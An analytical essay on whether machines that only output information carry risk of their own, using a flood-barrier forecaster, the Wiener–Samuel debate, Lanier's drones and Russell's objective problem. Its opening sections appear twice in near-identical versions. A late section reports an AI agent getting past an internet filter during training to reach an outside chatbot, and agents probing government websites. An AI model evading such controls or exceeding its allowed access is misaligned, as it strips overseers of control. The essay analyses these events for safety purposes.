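# Whether machines that only produce information pose risks independent of the actions they enable

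## What an information-only machine is, and what "independent of action" can mean

An information-only machine is a machine whose only outputs are signals for someone or something else to interpret, such as text, a number, a map or an alarm. Examples include weather models, credit-scoring programs, programs that mark suspicious shadows on X-rays, and chatbots with no access to other software. A spam filter qualifies if it only labels messages, but not if it deletes them. People disagree about whether such machines need safeguards of their own. A wrong number on a screen hurts nobody until a person or device responds to it, which suggests putting the safeguards on the person or device. But people build these machines to change what people and devices do, so the wrong number is still part of the cause of any harm that follows.

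The definition concerns only the machine's output. It leaves open how the machine works inside, how capable it is, and whether it has anything like a goal. Some related terms are easy to confuse with "information-only machine".

An actuator, such as a motor, a weapon release, or a command to a network, is the part of a system that directly changes the physical world or another system. An information-only machine has no actuator, although somebody may attach one later.

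A decision-support system gives people assessments or recommendations and leaves the decision to them. Software that lists likely diseases for a doctor is an example, unlike a pump that doses the patient by itself.

An agent is a system that selects its outputs for their effects on the world. A forecasting program would be an agent if it selected which figure to show based on what the reader would do in response.

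A machine can in principle be both information-only and an agent, because the first term describes its output channel and the second describes how it selects what to output. Much of the writing on advanced AI concerns this combination, usually called an "oracle". *Oracle AI*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, an online forum on reasoning and AI, defines an oracle as a superintelligent system that only answers questions and cannot act in the world. The entry notes that an oracle is still not causally isolated, since it receives questions and gives answers.

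The entry also classifies answering machines by their output. A predictor gives a probability distribution over future data, a question-answerer responds to a particular question, and an advisor responds to some version of "what ought we to do?". The difference matters even for very simple machines. If a machine gives the operator of a flood barrier a probability of flooding, the operator still has to weigh the harm of a flood against that of a needless closure. An instruction to close the gates already depends on how the programmer weighed the two, which the operator may not know.

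### The chain from output to harm

Suppose a port city lies behind a movable flood barrier. A computer takes in tide levels, river flow and weather data, and displays the probability that the next high tide will flood the city if the gates stay open. An operator reads the display and decides whether to raise the gates. Here "flood forecaster" means the computer, though at real barriers it is often a person's job title.

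The route from this machine to a disaster has six links: machine, output, recipient, belief, act, harm. The computer puts 5% on the screen when the true figure is far higher. The operator, who is the recipient, comes to believe the night will be quiet. She leaves the gates open (an omission counts as an act here), and the river floods the city. An overestimate also causes harm, because closing the gates needlessly stops ships from reaching the port.

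Any link can break. The operator may distrust the screen, or believe it and do nothing, or raise the gates when the water would have stayed low anyway. If the recipient is a device, a threshold takes the place of belief. A signal can also pass through several recipients in turn.

The chain gives a way to say exactly what "harm through action" covers. Write $H(o, b)$ for the total harm when the machine gives output $o$ and everyone behaves in way $b$. Let $o_0$ stand for no output and $b_0$ for how people behave without it, and let $o_1$ and $b_1$ stand for an actual output and how people behave once they have it. The difference that the output makes then splits in two:

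$$H(o_1, b_1) - H(o_0, b_0) = [H(o_1, b_1) - H(o_1, b_0)] + [H(o_1, b_0) - H(o_0, b_0)]$$

The first bracket is harm through action, which occurs only because a recipient acts, or fails to act, on the output. The second is harm without action, which would remain even if no recipient behaved differently because of the output. Statisticians separate the indirect effect of a treatment from its direct effect in much the same way. Either bracket can be negative, and for a good flood forecaster the first should be, because the operator prevents floods she would otherwise have missed.

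If a wrong flood forecast leads an operator to leave the gates open and a cellar floods, the harm comes through an action. A resident might instead see a forecast of a 95% chance of flooding when it is too late to leave. She acts no differently, but she spends the evening terrified, and that harm is independent of action. Whether such harms are ever large enough to matter is disputed.

### Unread, read and wired

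Now leave the computer alone and vary only what comes after it.

In the unread version, the screen glows in an empty room. The program runs and the percentage goes up and down with the tide, but nobody sees it. Apart from using some electricity, the machine seems to do nothing. (There is one catch. If the city sent its night watch home because it had bought a forecaster, then an unread screen leaves the city worse off than no screen. The harm there comes from people's reliance on having the machine, and no particular output has anything to do with it.)

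In the read version, the operator looks at the screen and decides, which is roughly how London's Thames Barrier works. According to the Environment Agency's *The Thames Barrier*, computer models forecast sea and river levels, fresh data reach the control room every minute, and staff can see dangerous conditions coming up to 36 hours ahead. A mathematical matrix of river flow, tide and surge guides the closure process, rather than any single water level, and an official called the Duty Controller makes the final decision. Forecasters work between the models and the Controller. "We don't decide whether we should close the Thames Barrier," one of them writes in the Environment Agency's *Keeping London safe from flooding* (2015); their job is to give the Controller the information for the decision. Their forecasts can be very good, as in December 2013, when they came within one centimetre for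 the record tide.

In the wired version, an engineer connects the forecast to the gates, which close when the predicted level passes a threshold. The Maeslant Barrier, near Hook of Holland in the Netherlands, works this way. Rijkswaterstaat, the Dutch agency that runs it, says on its page *Maeslant Barrier* that the barrier closes by itself when the predicted water level exceeds 3 metres above the Dutch reference level (roughly average sea level) near Rotterdam, or 2.9 metres near Dordrecht. A team stands by during a storm to intervene if necessary.

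The barrier first closed in 2007, but the forecast did not reach the normal closing level until storm Pia, on 21 December 2023. *Stormvloedrapport SR101* (Zijderveld, Netel and colleagues, 2024), the official account of that storm, gives the timetable. The barrier's computer paged the team at about one in the morning, when closing was expected at 20:10. A warning went to the port at 12:10 and a request to halt shipping at 16:30. The signals turned red at 18:30, the gates floated out at 20:10 as planned, and by about 21:30 they stood on the bed of the waterway. The computer ran the whole closure. The team was there to step in if the computer broke down or seemed about to make a wrong decision, and neither happened. Ships could not pass until nearly five the next morning. The water at Rotterdam peaked at 2.44 metres, against a forecast of 3.00 metres that assumed open gates, so the closure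 explains part of the difference.

The computer that did this shows that a system's name is a poor guide to which version it is. Its Dutch name, *Beslis Ondersteunend Systeem*, means roughly "decision-supporting system", but by the definition above it isn't one, because it makes the decision and people only supervise. CGI, the company that built it, calls it a decision and support system, which is closer.

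The machine seems to become dangerous when it is wired to the gates, because a fault in the program can then move a gate with no human decision in between. According to CGI, the Dutch ministry automated the barrier because it judged a computer safer than a person for this decision. CGI supports this by claiming that people fail in one decision out of every thousand, but the number is suspiciously round and CGI built the system it is defending. The ministry's choice is still a reminder that an actuator can lower the total risk even though it removes the human step.

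*MIL-STD-882E*, Robert E. Smith's (2012) slides on the US Department of Defense's system-safety standard, reproduces the standard's five-level ranking of software by how much control it has over a hazard. Level 1 software controls dangerous hardware with no possibility of intervention in time, while level 5 software neither controls such hardware nor provides safety-significant information. Software that only displays information can fall at different levels. It belongs in level 4 if operators use the information in their decisions but need not act on it to avoid an accident. A display that calls for immediate action by the operator belongs in level 2, along with software that controls the hardware itself but leaves time for an independent safeguard to intervene.

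For the barrier, this would plausibly put a wired forecaster with a safeguard behind it in the same class as a screen that an operator must obey within minutes. A screen that she has time to check against other gauges would rank lower. The level, together with the severity of the possible accident, sets how rigorously engineers must analyse and test the software. The standard is still in force in an amended edition, the US Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023). The ranking is a convention agreed by experts and includes no accident statistics, so it cannot prove that screens are as dangerous as direct connections. It does show that people with practical responsibility for the matter classified software mainly by what could still prevent an accident after it failed, rather than by whether it provided information or exercised control.

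### Three questions in one phrase

I think it would be a mistake to look for a single point where the danger starts, because "risk independent of action" can mean several things. If it starts with a wire from the machine to the gates, we have to explain what is different about an operator who raises the gates every time the screen shows more than 50%, since she does what the wire would do, only more slowly. Saying that it starts with the reader leaves us to explain why a printed tide table seems so harmless.

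## What an information-only machine is, and what "independent of action" can mean

An information-only machine outputs only signals for someone or something else to interpret, such as text, a number, a map or an alarm. Examples include weather models, credit-scoring programs, programs that mark suspicious shadows on X-rays, and chatbots with no access to other software. A spam filter qualifies if it labels a message and leaves it in the inbox, but not if it deletes the message. People disagree about whether such machines need safeguards of their own. A wrong number on a screen seems to hurt nobody until a person or device responds to it, which suggests placing the safeguards on the person or device. But people build these machines to change what people and devices do, so it would be odd to ignore the number's part in any harm that follows.

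The definition concerns only the machine's output. It leaves open how the machine works inside, how capable it is, and whether it has anything like a goal. Some related terms are easy to confuse with "information-only machine".

An actuator, such as a motor, a weapon release or a command to a network, is the part of a system that directly changes the physical world or another system. An information-only machine has no actuator, although somebody may attach one later.

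A decision-support system gives people assessments or recommendations and leaves the decision to them. Software that lists likely diseases for a doctor is an example, unlike a pump that doses the patient by itself.

An agent is a system that chooses its outputs for the effects they will have on the world. A forecasting program would be an agent if it chose its forecasts because of what readers would do after seeing them.

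A machine can in principle be both information-only and an agent, because "information-only" describes its output channel and "agent" describes how it selects its output. Writers on advanced AI worry about this combination in particular. They usually call a question-answering machine an "oracle". *Oracle AI*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, an online forum on reasoning and AI, defines this as a superintelligent system that only answers questions and cannot act in the world. The entry says that an oracle with goals is still not causally isolated, since questions go in and answers come out.

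The wiki also classifies answering machines by their output. A predictor gives a probability distribution over future data, a question-answerer responds to a particular question, and an advisor responds to some version of "what ought we to do?". The difference matters even for very simple machines. If a machine gives the operator of a flood barrier a probability of flooding, the operator still has to weigh a flood against a needless closure. If it outputs "close the gates" instead, the programmer has already done that weighing, and the operator may not know how.

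### The chain from output to harm

Suppose a port city lies behind a movable flood barrier. A computer takes in tide levels, river flow and weather data, and displays the probability that the next high tide will flood the city if the gates stay open. An operator reads the display and decides whether to raise the gates. "Flood forecaster" here means the computer, not a person with that job title.

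The chain from this machine to a disaster has six links: machine, output, recipient, belief, act, harm. The computer displays 5% when the true figure is far higher, so the operator, who is the recipient, believes the night will be quiet. She leaves the gates open (an omission counts as an act here), and the river floods the city. An overestimate also does damage, since closing the gates needlessly stops ships from reaching the port.

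Any link in this chain can break. The operator may distrust the screen, believe it but do nothing, or raise the gates when the water would have stayed low anyway. If the recipient is a device, a threshold takes the place of the belief. There can also be several recipients, each passing a signal to the next.

The chain gives a way to say exactly what "harm through action" covers. Write $H(o, b)$ for the total harm when the machine gives output $o$ and everyone behaves in way $b$. Let $o_0$ stand for no output and $b_0$ for how people behave without it, and let $o_1$ and $b_1$ stand for an actual output and how people behave once they have it. The difference that the output makes then splits in two:

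$$H(o_1, b_1) - H(o_0, b_0) = [H(o_1, b_1) - H(o_1, b_0)] + [H(o_1, b_0) - H(o_0, b_0)]$$

The first bracket is harm through action, which occurs only because a recipient acts, or fails to act, on the output. The second is harm without action, which would remain even if no recipient behaved differently because of the output. Statisticians separate a treatment's indirect effect from its direct effect in much the same way. Either bracket can be negative. The first should be negative for a good flood forecaster, because the operator prevents floods that she would otherwise have missed.

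A flooded cellar belongs in the first category if a wrong figure led the operator to leave the gates open. The second category includes the distress of a resident who sees a figure of 95% when it is too late to leave. She does nothing differently, but she spends the evening terrified. People disagree about whether anything in the second category is ever large enough to matter.

### Unread, read and wired

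Now leave the computer alone and vary only what comes after it.

In the unread version, the screen glows in an empty room. The program runs and the percentage goes up and down with the tide, but nobody sees it. Apart from using some electricity, the machine seems to do nothing. (There is one catch. If the city sent its night watch home because it had bought a forecaster, then an unread screen leaves the city worse off than no screen. The harm there comes from people's reliance on having the machine, and no particular output has anything to do with it.)

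In the read version, the operator looks at the screen and decides. The Thames Barrier in London works roughly this way. According to the Environment Agency's *The Thames Barrier*, computer models forecast sea and river levels, fresh data reach the control room every minute, and staff can forecast dangerous conditions up to 36 hours ahead. No single water level triggers a closure. A mathematical matrix of river flow, tide and surge guides the process, and an official called the Duty Controller makes the final decision. Human forecasters work between the models and the Controller, so the information is passed on at least twice before anyone moves a gate. "We don't decide whether we should close the Thames Barrier," writes one forecaster in the Environment Agency's *Keeping London safe from flooding* (2015); their job is to give the Controller the information for the decision.

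In the wired version, an engineer connects the forecast to the gates, which close when the predicted water level passes a threshold. The Netherlands has a barrier of this type near Hook of Holland. According to *Maeslant Barrier*, a page by Rijkswaterstaat, the Dutch agency that runs it, the barrier closes by itself when the predicted water level is more than 3 metres above the Dutch reference level (roughly average sea level) near Rotterdam, or 2.9 metres near Dordrecht. A team stands by during a storm to intervene if necessary.

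The barrier first closed in 2007, but it did not close automatically at the normal closing level until storm Pia, on 21 December 2023. *Stormvloedrapport SR101* (Zijderveld, Netel and colleagues, 2024), the official account of that storm, gives the timetable. At about 01:00 the barrier's computer paged the team, with closure expected at 20:10. The port received a warning at 12:10 and a request to halt shipping at 16:30. The signals turned red at 18:30, the gates floated out at 20:10 as planned, and by about 21:30 they stood on the bed of the waterway. The computer ran the whole closure. The team was there to step in if the computer broke down or seemed about to make a wrong decision, and neither happened. Ships could not pass until nearly 05:00 the next morning. The forecast for Rotterdam was 3.00 metres with the gates open, but the water peaked at 2.44 metres, so the forecast looks wrong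 in hindsight because the closure worked.

A system's name is a poor guide to which version it is. The Dutch name of the computer just described, *Beslis Ondersteunend Systeem*, means roughly "decision-supporting system", but it doesn't meet the definition above, because it makes the decision and people supervise. CGI, the company that built it, calls it a "decision and support system", which is closer.

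The wired version adds a danger, because a fault in the program can move a gate with no human decision in between, but an actuator can also lower the total risk. According to CGI, the Dutch ministry automated the barrier because it judged a computer safer than a person for this decision. CGI supports this by claiming that people fail in one decision out of every thousand, though it is defending a product it built and the figure is suspiciously round.

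*MIL-STD-882E*, a set of slides by Robert E. Smith (2012), reproduces the five-level ranking of software in the US Department of Defense's system-safety standard, which is based on how much control the software has over a hazard. Level 1 software controls potentially dangerous hardware with no possibility of safe intervention, and level 5 software neither controls such hardware nor provides safety-significant information. Some displays fall in level 4, which covers software whose information operators use in their decisions but need not act on to avoid an accident. But a display that calls for immediate action by the operator falls in level 2, along with software that controls the hardware itself but leaves time for an independent safeguard to work.

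For the barrier, this ranking would plausibly put a wired forecaster with a safeguard behind it in the same class as a screen that an operator must obey within minutes. A screen that she has time to check against other gauges would rank lower. The level, together with the severity of the possible accident, determines how rigorously engineers must analyse and test the software. The standard is still active in an amended edition, the US Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023). The ranking is a convention and includes no accident statistics, so it cannot prove that screens are as dangerous as wired systems. Still, people with practical responsibility for safety classified software mainly by how much stands between its failure and an accident, rather than by whether it informs or controls.

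### Three questions in one phrase

An operator who raises the gates every time the screen shows more than 50% does what a wire from the machine to the gates would do, only more slowly. Anyone who thinks the danger starts with the wire has to account for her. If the danger starts when a person reads the output instead, it is unclear why a printed tide table seems so harmless. Part of the difficulty is that "risk independent of action" can mean several things, and people who argue about it often have different ones in mind.

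The harm-without-action question is whether harm can occur even if nobody acts. It concerns the second bracket in the equation, and the resident's terror is a small example of such harm.

The steering question is whether the machine can bring about acts that the recipient would not otherwise have chosen. In a loose sense, it plainly can. An operator who planned to leave the gates open sees an 80% chance of flooding and raises them, and nobody finds that sinister, since she wants a dry city and the figure helped her get one. The narrower, contested question is whether the output can lead her to do something she would reject if she kept her own aims and had an accurate picture. A screen that showed 80% when the calculation gave 20% could do this. A screen that showed only true readings could also do it, though less obviously, if the program selected which ones to show.

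The control question is whether to restrict the machine itself, for example by testing it before release or limiting who may have it, as well as the people and devices that use its output. This is a policy question, so the answer depends on costs and on whom a regulator can reach, as well as on facts about harm and influence. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, said the danger comes "not from the machine itself but from what man makes of it", as quoted in an editor's introduction to an essay by Steven Pinker. That leans towards no, though people also design the machine and install it in a control room.

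The EU uses a similar phrase, "independence of action", in a different sense, to mean that a system can run without human involvement at every step. The EU's AI Act covers systems whose outputs, including predictions and recommendations, "can influence physical or virtual environments". Under the European Commission's non-binding *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), a program that turns a person's input into a recommendation on its own has "some degree of independence of action". A flood forecaster that only displays a percentage would have this independence, whether or not it could hurt anyone.

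A person can consistently answer yes to one of the three questions and no to another. In *The Myth Of AI* (2014), the computer scientist Jaron Lanier holds that nobody can tell where measurement ends and manipulation begins in recommendation engines, which is close to a yes on steering. He also places the danger of killer drones in the actuator and thinks that going after the algorithm is misdirected, which is a no on control, at least for that case. A safety engineer who works to the military standard can hold the reverse. The engineer can think that all the harm from a display comes through the operator's acts, and that the operator does what she would want to do given what she sees, but that the display still needs strict testing because she has nothing else to go on. Someone else might grant that forecasts frighten people who can do nothing about them, and still think it absurd to license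 forecasters for that reason.

Four positions recur in the debate, and each answers some of these questions more directly than others:

- Danger lies in what a machine is connected to, so the thing to watch is the actuator at the end of the wire.
- Information matters only through its use, so an output that would change nobody's decision has neither value nor cost.
- Computation is already action, so a computer in a military warning system takes part in events before anyone fires a weapon.
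- A machine that only answers questions can itself be dangerous, because an oracle with aims of its own could have large effects through its answers alone.

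## The view that danger lies in what a machine is connected to

Someone who takes this view would put every safeguard on the gates and the operator, and none on the flood forecaster. A computer without an actuator cannot move a gate, so anyone worried about floods should look at what happens after the forecast appears on the screen. The dispute goes back at least to 1960, when American industry was adopting computers quickly. According to Hong's *Man and Machine in the 1960s* (2004), US manufacturers used seven general-purpose digital computers in 1951 and 7,500 within ten years.

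### Wiener and Samuel on what people put into a machine

Many people at the time assumed that nothing can come out of a machine that nobody has put into it, and inferred that people could always step in and correct it. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, rejected this, and his main evidence was a program that played checkers (draughts). In the simplest case such a program gives each possible move $m$ a score

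$$s(m) = w_1 f_1(m) + w_2 f_2(m) + \dots + w_n f_n(m)$$

and plays the move with the highest score. Each $f$ measures one feature of the move, such as the pieces it gains or how freely the remaining pieces can move, and each $w$ is a weight that determines how much the feature counts. A program that cannot learn keeps the weights its programmer chose. A learning program stops playing from time to time, goes back over the record of past games, works out which weights best separate the wins from the losses, and carries on with those. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, such programs were clearly better than the people who had programmed them, although they were still clumsy at finishing off a game.

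Wiener concluded that machines can exceed some of their designers' limitations, which can make them both effective and dangerous. Once a program adjusts its own strategy, its designer and operator no longer follow many of the steps by which it reaches a conclusion, so they may not realise that they should intervene. Wiener thought the speed of machines made this worse, since people might not find out until too late that they should turn one off. He also compared a capable machine to an educated Greek slave in ancient Rome, who must often have controlled a less intelligent master. The slave presumably did this by giving advice, so the comparison, unlike most of Wiener's other examples, fits a machine that only informs.

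Arthur Samuel, an IBM researcher who had written the company's checkers program, replied in the same journal that September. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces the core of his reply, which amounts to this argument:

1. A machine has no will, and unless it malfunctions, nothing comes out of it that people have not put in.
2. What looks like an intention in a machine is either one that the programmer specified in advance or one that follows from those by the programmer's rules.
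3. A machine does nothing until somebody has instructed it how to proceed.
4. So, malfunctions aside, any danger comes from the people who program and use the machine, and the machine adds none of its own.

Samuel's other writings state the conclusion more clearly. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man", and Samuel (1981) still objected to people "flaying the computer for man's failings". The conclusion was convenient for IBM, which sold computers, though that doesn't make the argument wrong. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist* shows a 1960 newspaper headline in which IBM's experts assure the public that electronic brains will not take over.

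The premises are hard to deny for a checkers program, but "put in" can mean two things. Samuel put in the list of features and the rule for adjusting the weights. In a sense he put in the weights too, because they followed from the rule and the record of games. But he did not know what they would be, just as someone who writes down the rules of arithmetic doesn't know the product of every pair of numbers. Tracing an output back to a person's instructions doesn't show that the person could have foreseen it.

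In another of Wiener's examples, an owner programs a bottle factory for maximum productivity, and it makes so many unsaleable bottles that he goes bankrupt before he learns that he should have stopped it. The factory has no will, and its only aim is the one the owner gave it, so it satisfies all of Samuel's premises. Samuel's argument rules out a machine that rebels, but Wiener was at least as worried about one that carries out a badly stated purpose.

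Samuel and Wiener disagreed less about whether machines have a will than their quarrel suggests. Samuel quotes an earlier paper, from about 1952, in which Wiener held that the dangers of machines were "merely those of a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings". Wiener also blamed people in a U.S. News & World Report interview, *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, where he called the danger "essentially intellectual laziness" about what machines can and cannot do. The two disagreed mainly about whether blaming people removes the need to watch the machine.

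As a defence of information-only machines, Samuel's argument also proves too much, because it applies equally to machines that control physical equipment. The computer that closes the Maeslant Barrier, a Dutch storm surge barrier, has no will and follows its programmers' rules, but the Dutch still need to test it. The defence needs a reason to treat machines that only display information differently.

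In 1981, Samuel wrote that people in the early 1950s had underestimated how hard it would be to connect computers to the physical world. Even menial factory jobs turned out to depend heavily on vision, which delayed the automatic factory. Meanwhile, computers stored and processed information far better than Wiener had expected. So a machine can become much better at handling information without becoming much better at moving things. But then much of the computer's influence in those decades must have come through people who read its output.

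### Lanier's drones

In a 2014 thought experiment, Jaron Lanier separates the machine from its actuator. He imagines a small assassination drone that anyone can make cheaply on a 3D printer. In one scenario, disaffected teenagers or terrorists make large numbers of them and kill people at random. In another, a self-directed algorithm takes over 3D printers and sends out the same drones. He adds that with enough drones, even a random process could be behind them. People die in every case, and the drone is the only thing the cases share, so he concludes that "the part that causes the problem is the actuator".

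He concludes that society has to find some way to stop such drones from spreading, and that the teenagers would still have them even if AI were prevented from ever existing. He suspects that people in technology talk about AI because the political problem of stopping the drones is so uncomfortable.

The policy argument has considerable merit, because a limit on drones protects people whether the danger comes from teenagers, algorithms or chance, while a limit on algorithms addresses only one of these sources. The same applies to more ordinary actuators. A lock that stops a flood gate from moving while a ship is passing protects the ship from a bad forecast, a careless operator or a short circuit, and the engineer who fits it does not need to know which will occur.

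But the controller, meaning whatever directs the drones, may still matter. Lanier's scenarios make it plausible that nobody would die without the drones, whatever the controller. They do not show that the same number of drones would kill the same number of people under every controller. Lanier assumes this when he describes the algorithm as "doing exactly the same thing" as the teenagers.

The following numbers are invented, but they show how much the assumption hides:

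| Controller | Share of drones that kill someone | Deaths with 1,000 drones | Deaths with 100 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 1% | 10 | 1 |
| Teenagers | 10% | 100 | 10 |
| Algorithm | 90% | 900 | 90 |

If the algorithm is in charge, removing nine drones in ten saves 810 lives, while keeping all the drones and replacing the algorithm with chance saves 890. The actuator is necessary in every row, but a government can't infer from that where a given amount of effort will do the most good.

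A controller can also affect whom the drones kill and how long the attacks last. The police can arrest teenagers or persuade them to stop, and drones that fly at random do not change course when people stay indoors. A good enough algorithm might keep adapting to whatever the defenders did. In Lanier's own scenario, the algorithm also takes over the printers and makes its own actuators. The number of drones then depends on the controller, so we can no longer hold that number fixed while we vary the controller.

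Lanier also ignored the algorithm because he thought none in 2014 was good enough to run such an attack. He may well have been right about the technology of that year, but that leaves open how much a better algorithm would matter.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI, answered Lanier in a footnote to *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"* (2014). The footnote compares his claim to saying that humans rule the planet because of their actuators rather than their intelligence. This is a fair reply to the idea that controllers hardly matter, since chimpanzees have capable hands too and do not rule the planet. It is less helpful for a machine with no actuators, because humans without hands would not have come to rule it either. The same footnote answers another contributor with the case of Knight Capital, a firm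 that automated trading algorithms nearly bankrupted before anyone could react. Those algorithms sent orders straight to the market, so the case fits fairly well with Lanier's advice to look at the connection.

As a defender of the view could point out, an information-only machine has no drones to direct. But it can still add to the danger if someone else has drones. Suppose the teenagers ask a chatbot how to aim their drones better, and the share who kill someone rises from 10% to 50%. Deaths rise from 100 to 500, although the chatbot isn't connected to any drone. The teenagers supply the actuator and the chatbot improves the controller. The defender can still argue that the government should go after the drones and the teenagers, and perhaps it should. But that argument is about which safeguard works best, not whether the machine contributes to the danger.

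### Russell on objectives that leave something out

Other contributors to the 2014 discussion debated what goals a capable machine would have. Steven Pinker objected to stories in which robots depose their masters, arguing that "being smart is not the same as wanting something", which is close to Samuel's premise about the will. MIRI agreed that intelligence and goals are separate, but worried that acquiring resources and removing threats would help a machine achieve almost any goal, including a harmless one such as calculating digits of pi.

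Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, gave a more general account of the problem, and AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell's description of AI risk* quotes the central passage. Russell was concerned about machines that make high-quality decisions, where quality means how well the expected outcome scores on the objective people gave the machine. That objective may leave out things people care about. If it depends on only $k$ of the $n$ variables the machine can affect, Russell argued, the machine will often set the others to extreme values.

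The flood barrier shows why. Let $x$ be the number of hours a day that the gates are closed and $y$ the number of hours that ships can pass, so that $x + y = 24$. The programmer asks for as little flooding as possible, which depends only on $x$, so $n$ is 2 and $k$ is 1. If every extra hour of closure reduces the chance of a flood even slightly, the best solution is $x = 24$ and $y = 0$, and no ship ever reaches the port again. This happens because the objective gives no value to the passage of ships, not because the program is hostile to them.

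This answers part of Lanier's point. Restricting the actuator works well for assassination drones, because hardly anyone has a good use for them. But the city needs the gates, and a rule that kept computers away from every useful actuator would lose most of the benefit of automation. If the trouble comes from a badly chosen objective, someone has to examine the controller as well. Wiener had reached much the same conclusion from his bottle factory, when he warned that people had better be sure the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want.

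However, Russell's argument does not show that a machine without an actuator needs control. If the barrier's program could only display advice, it would recommend keeping the gates closed forever, and the operator would ignore it because she can see the harbour and knows what the objective left out. The danger would return if the omission were harder to spot. A program that recommended closing an hour early on every stormy night might cost the port a great deal before anyone noticed, since each recommendation would look like ordinary caution.

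Russell himself gave connections some weight. He worried especially about a highly capable decision-maker connected through the internet to the world's infrastructure, but he also listed billions of screens, which only display information. His remedy also differed from Lanier's. He wanted researchers to build systems that provably share human values, which means changing the machine itself, though he did not want governments to regulate basic research.

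### Capability and power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, defend a more careful version of the view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish a system's capability from its power, by which they mean its ability to change its environment. A system can become more capable without becoming more powerful, because people decide what to connect it to and which permissions to give it. They would therefore focus on limiting power through methods engineers already use, such as monitoring, fail-safes and giving each program only the permissions its task requires.

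This version avoids the gap in the drone argument. Narayanan and Kapoor can accept that a brilliant controller would do far more damage with a thousand drones than random control would, and for them that is a reason not to give the controller the drones.

A harder case for this view is a machine that gains power as it becomes more capable, without anyone deciding that it should. Suppose the flood forecaster improves until it is wrong on one night in a thousand instead of one in ten. Nobody has connected it to anything new, but the operator may stop checking the other gauges, and her managers may stop asking her to. After a few years, she moves the gates whenever the forecast changes, much as if the forecaster were wired to them. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that the managers chose to allow this and could instead require a second source before each closure. That is true, but it means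 someone has to monitor how people use a machine that has no formal power.

In a guide to the essay later in 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor stressed that "normal" does not mean mundane, and that many steps separate a gain in capability from its effects on society. Each step gives people a chance to refuse a connection or add a safeguard. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, disputed this in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). It expects people to adopt capable AI much faster, and it doubts that outside controls are enough if the system's own goals are wrong. The speed of adoption matters because organisations that take decades to hand over important tasks can learn from small failures along the way, but they will learn much less if the handover takes two or three years.

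### OpenAI's pause on tool use

OpenAI made a distinction of this sort in September 2026, when it said it would pause other "training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Inference means running a trained model. Tools are software a model can operate, such as a web browser or a program that runs code.

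The pause applied only to models with tools, which gives the view some support. Its wording did not cover a model that only wrote text for people to read, even if that model was as capable as the ones OpenAI stopped. Cutting off tools also makes sense as an emergency measure, because it works before anyone knows why a model misbehaved.

But the pause applied only to the most capable models. If only the actuator mattered, OpenAI would have had the same reason to take tools away from its weaker models, but it left them out of the pause. The pause therefore fits the table of drones better than it fits Lanier's conclusion, since OpenAI acted where a strong controller had a connection. The pause also covered training, so OpenAI did not leave the safeguards to whoever eventually used the models.

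The incident that led to the pause raises a problem for relying on control of a machine's connections. By OpenAI's account, on 20 September an agent in a training run got past a filter on internet address look-ups and sent a query to an outside chatbot. OpenAI had set up the filter to limit what the agent could reach. (The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents, in which agents had probed US government websites.) Engineers can be wrong about what a machine is connected to, and a more capable machine will probably find more of their mistakes.

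That agent already had tools, so the incident is poor evidence about machines that only produce text. The wording of the pause also doesn't show whether OpenAI considers such machines safe. Its agents had just reached systems it meant to keep them away from, so it had an urgent reason to deal with tools first, whatever it thought about text-only machines.

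## The view that information matters only through its use

A model without tools can still write text, and the person who reads it may have tools. If information matters only through its use, the text matters exactly as much as the difference it makes to what people do. Decision theory, the study of choice under uncertainty, makes this idea precise enough to use in calculations.

### What a forecast is worth

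Claude Shannon, the engineer who founded information theory in the 1940s, measured information without asking what anyone does with it. His measure depends only on how probable each message is. If a flood has probability $p$, a reliable report of whether it will happen carries on average

$$-p \log_2 p - (1-p) \log_2 (1-p)$$

bits, which is about 0.47 when $p$ is 10%. A report about anything else with a 10% chance carries the same amount, even if nobody cares about the answer. This suits an engineer designing a telephone line, which has to carry whatever people say. Shannon's expositor Warren Weaver warned readers about the word "information" for this reason. A message full of meaning and a piece of pure nonsense can contain equal amounts of it, as Weaver explained in *Brief Excerpts from Warren Weaver’s Introduction*.

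Howard (1966), in *Information Value Theory*, argued that probabilities alone cannot show how much an uncertainty matters to someone making a decision. If you are as likely to lose all your money in the stock market as to eat whale steak for supper, news of either event contains the same amount of Shannon information. To value the news, you also need to know the consequences of each event and what you could do about it.

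The value of information is the expected result of the best choice after the signal, minus the expected result of the best choice before it. Write $P(w)$ for the probability of a state of the world $w$, $P(s)$ for the probability of a signal $s$, and $u(a, w)$ for how good the result is if the decision-maker does $a$ in state $w$. Then the value is

$$\sum_s P(s) \max_a \sum_w P(w \mid s)\, u(a, w) \;-\; \max_a \sum_w P(w)\, u(a, w)$$

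In the port city with the movable barrier, the chance of a flood at the next high tide is 10%. An unprotected flood costs the city 100, and raising the barrier costs 20 and prevents all the damage. Without a forecast, the operator loses 20 if she raises the barrier and 10 on average if she leaves it down, so she leaves it down. A perfect forecast lets her raise it only before floods, which cuts the expected loss to $0.1 \times 20 = 2$. The forecast is therefore worth 8 per tide. Howard imagined buying such certainty from a clairvoyant because the value of a perfect forecast is an upper limit on what anyone should pay for an ordinary one.

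Suppose a forecaster catches 90% of floods and gives false alarms before 10% of the tides that bring no flood. It sounds an alarm before 18% of all tides, and half of those bring a flood. After an alarm, the operator should raise the gates, because the loss from raising them is 20 and the expected loss from leaving them open is half of 100. Without an alarm, the chance of a flood is about 1.2%, so she should leave them open. The expected loss per tide is $0.18 \times 20 + 0.01 \times 100 = 4.6$.

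| Forecaster | Expected loss per tide | Value of the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | |
| Perfect | 2 | 8 |
| Catches 90% of floods, false alarms on 10% of dry days | 4.6 | 5.4 |
| Catches 90% of floods, false alarms on 50% of dry days | 10 | 0 |
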